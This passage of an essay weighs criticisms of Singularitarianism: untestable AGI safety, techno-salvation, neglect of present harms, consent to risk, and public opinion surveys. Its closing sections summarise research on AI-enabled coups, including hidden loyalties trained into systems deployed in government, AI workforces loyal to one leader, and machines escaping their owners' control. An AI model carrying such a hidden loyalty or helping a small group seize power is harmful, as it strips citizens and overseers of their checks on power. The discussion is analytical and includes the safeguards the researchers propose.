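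Brennan also thinks the label gets something right. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI and Andreessen wants to accelerate it, but both assume that human minds are not special and that AI will largely decide the future. In the same way, a medieval peasant listening to Republicans and Democrats argue would notice how much they agree about voting and free speech. An outsider can reasonably ask why a debate about everyone's future starts from these assumptions.

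The paper's best argument is about safety testing and has nothing to do with eugenics. In the abstract, reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, Gebru and Torres argue that engineers can test a system built for a specific purpose, but nobody can properly test an undefined system like AGI for safety. An engineer can test how much weight a bridge bears because she knows what the bridge is for. If a machine is supposed to do any task, no list of tests can cover everything it might do. Companies can still test for particular dangers, such as help with making weapons, which reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. Yudkowsky and Soares, whose movement Gebru and Torres consider part of the problem, also believe that nobody can safely try out a superintelligence.

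### Salvation by technology

Adam Becker, a science journalist trained as an astrophysicist, argues more broadly in *More Everything Forever* (2025) that many technology billionaires believe in salvation by technology. In his view, this belief lets them treat every problem as a technical one, expect endless growth for their companies, and think of themselves as above ordinary limits, including death. He supports this with interviews and physics. Mars, for instance, has almost no air, dangerous radiation and poisonous soil, so it would make a poor refuge from a disaster on Earth.

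Becker also argues that exponential growth always ends. If humanity's energy use grew by 3 per cent a year, it would reach the Sun's whole output in about a thousand years. This is a strong objection to promises of endless growth but, like Thorstad's point about physical limits, it is a weaker objection to the argument for superintelligence.

Becker's account of motives has the same limits as Horgan's. When billionaires profit from a belief, their support for it is weak evidence that it's true. But Yudkowsky now wants to shut down the billionaires' most valuable projects, so profit can't explain why he expects superintelligence.

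### Neglect of present harm

Floridi called Singularitarianism a "rich-world preoccupation" that distracts people from famine, poverty, terrorism and environmental disasters. Gebru and Torres argue that it also distracts people from the harm AI already does, for example when companies use biased software to make decisions about people's lives.

Brennan replies that Torres has found little evidence of people acting on the most extreme thought experiments, and points out that large funders in effective altruism support both malaria programmes and work on the distant future. Brennan argues that the real dispute is factual, since someone who expects AI to kill everyone within thirty years will worry about it more than about climate change, whatever their philosophy.

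This defends effective altruists better than it defends the early Singularitarians, who said openly that most other work could wait. But they had little money to divert. If the Singularity Institute's entire 2011 budget of $500,000 had gone to a charity that saves a life for $5,000, the charity could have saved a hundred people. The loss was probably smaller, since many of the Institute's donors would not have given their money to such a charity instead.

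Yudkowsky acknowledged this cost to Horgan. If superintelligence is impossible or harmless, he said, his institute's work has wasted money that could have bought mosquito nets. But if the danger is real and nobody deals with it, AI will later kill the children those nets saved. This is a fair way to compare two uses of a donor's money, but it doesn't excuse an AI company that harms people today. Such a company could usually correct a biased hiring program without giving up any work on superintelligence.

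### Sharing a fate and choosing it

Globalism requires Singularitarians to share humanity's fate, but not to ask its permission. Similarly, a driver who takes a mountain road too fast has a reason to be careful because she risks her own life along with her passengers', but that doesn't mean they have agreed to the speed.

People who share a danger also may not find it equally acceptable. If a dying man builds a superintelligence in the hope of a cure, he exposes a healthy parent of small children to a risk that the parent did not choose.

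Worley's advice to readers who worried about trusting their future to others was to learn about the Singularity and help make it safe. He asked those who were frightened not to block the work, and promised that a safe Singularity would let them go on living much as they do now while others transcended. People get that choice only if the project succeeds, and failure would also kill those who wanted no part in it. He wrote that Singularitarians were interested in finding people who could help, not in spreading their ideas to everyone.

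Coherent extrapolated volition would in a sense consult everyone's wishes, but only after somebody had built the machine. People also haven't given permission for something just because they would want it if they knew more. A surgeon still has to ask for a patient's consent, even when sure that the patient would agree if they understood the operation.

The best reply is that stopping also imposes a decision on people who never agreed to it. If superintelligence would cure a woman's cancer, she might die because of a ban that nobody asked her about. Since no policy will have everyone's consent, people need some fair procedure for deciding, such as a vote or a treaty. Still, nobody could reconsider after a failed superintelligence, whereas a country can lift a ban after a year, although some people will die in the meantime.

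### What the public wants

Nobody has held such a vote, but there are surveys. In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025, 64 per cent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 per cent favoured the present course of fast development with little regulation. In a YouGov survey of 2,344 British adults for the campaign group ControlAI in January 2025, 60 per cent supported a ban on developing AI smarter than humans.

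Both sponsors campaign for restrictions. Because of its wording, the American figure combines people who would accept a safe superintelligence with people who would never accept one. Worley, who wanted the Singularity "as safely as possible", might have agreed with the 64 per cent. Neither figure shows how many people would accept a small risk of extinction in return for an end to disease. The United States and Britain together also have only about 5 per cent of the world's people.

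Still, the results are too lopsided for anyone to claim that the public has tacitly agreed. AI experts also expect much more good from AI than the public does. In Pew Research Center surveys published in April 2025, 56 per cent of about 1,000 AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17 per cent of 5,410 American adults. The experts may be right because they know more, or too hopeful because their careers depend on AI. Either way, if they decide alone, they will probably accept risks that the public would not.

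### Nobody left to refuse

Yudkowsky did not expect the first builders of a superintelligence to rule everyone else, because differences between humans would mean so little to it. Under the Principles, someone who did expect this could still be a Singularitarian if they were willing to let another Singularitarian build the machine, even if they were unwilling to let the rest of humanity decide.

Later work on AI and power examines machines that obey their owners. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a very small group seize control of a country. Today, anyone who tries this needs soldiers and officials, who may refuse or warn others. Suppose a coup needs a thousand people, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is about one in 23,000. If AI does the work of all but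 ten of them, that chance rises to about 90 per cent.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. The head of a company or government could build an AI workforce loyal to him personally. Someone could train a hidden loyalty into systems that other people then install in the army or civil service. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, persuade and hack. A system far short of superintelligence might be enough, so this danger could arrive before any machine is powerful enough to escape its owners' control.

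People could also lose power without a coup. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A government that gets its revenue and its army from machines has less reason to listen to its citizens, much as some governments funded by oil have little need to please taxpayers.

The builders have worried about this too. In September 2017, while OpenAI's founders were negotiating who would control the company, Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman. He reminded Musk that they had started OpenAI partly because they feared that Demis Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship". He wrote that it would therefore be a bad idea to set up a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose to.

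Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI developers make their systems refuse to help with coups, let outsiders inspect them for hidden loyalties, and share access to the most capable ones among several institutions. A worldwide ban on superintelligence would prevent some of these dangers, but its enforcers would need a lot of power. Brennan makes this objection to Torres, who supports a moratorium on AI research but criticized Yudkowsky for being willing to enforce one militarily.
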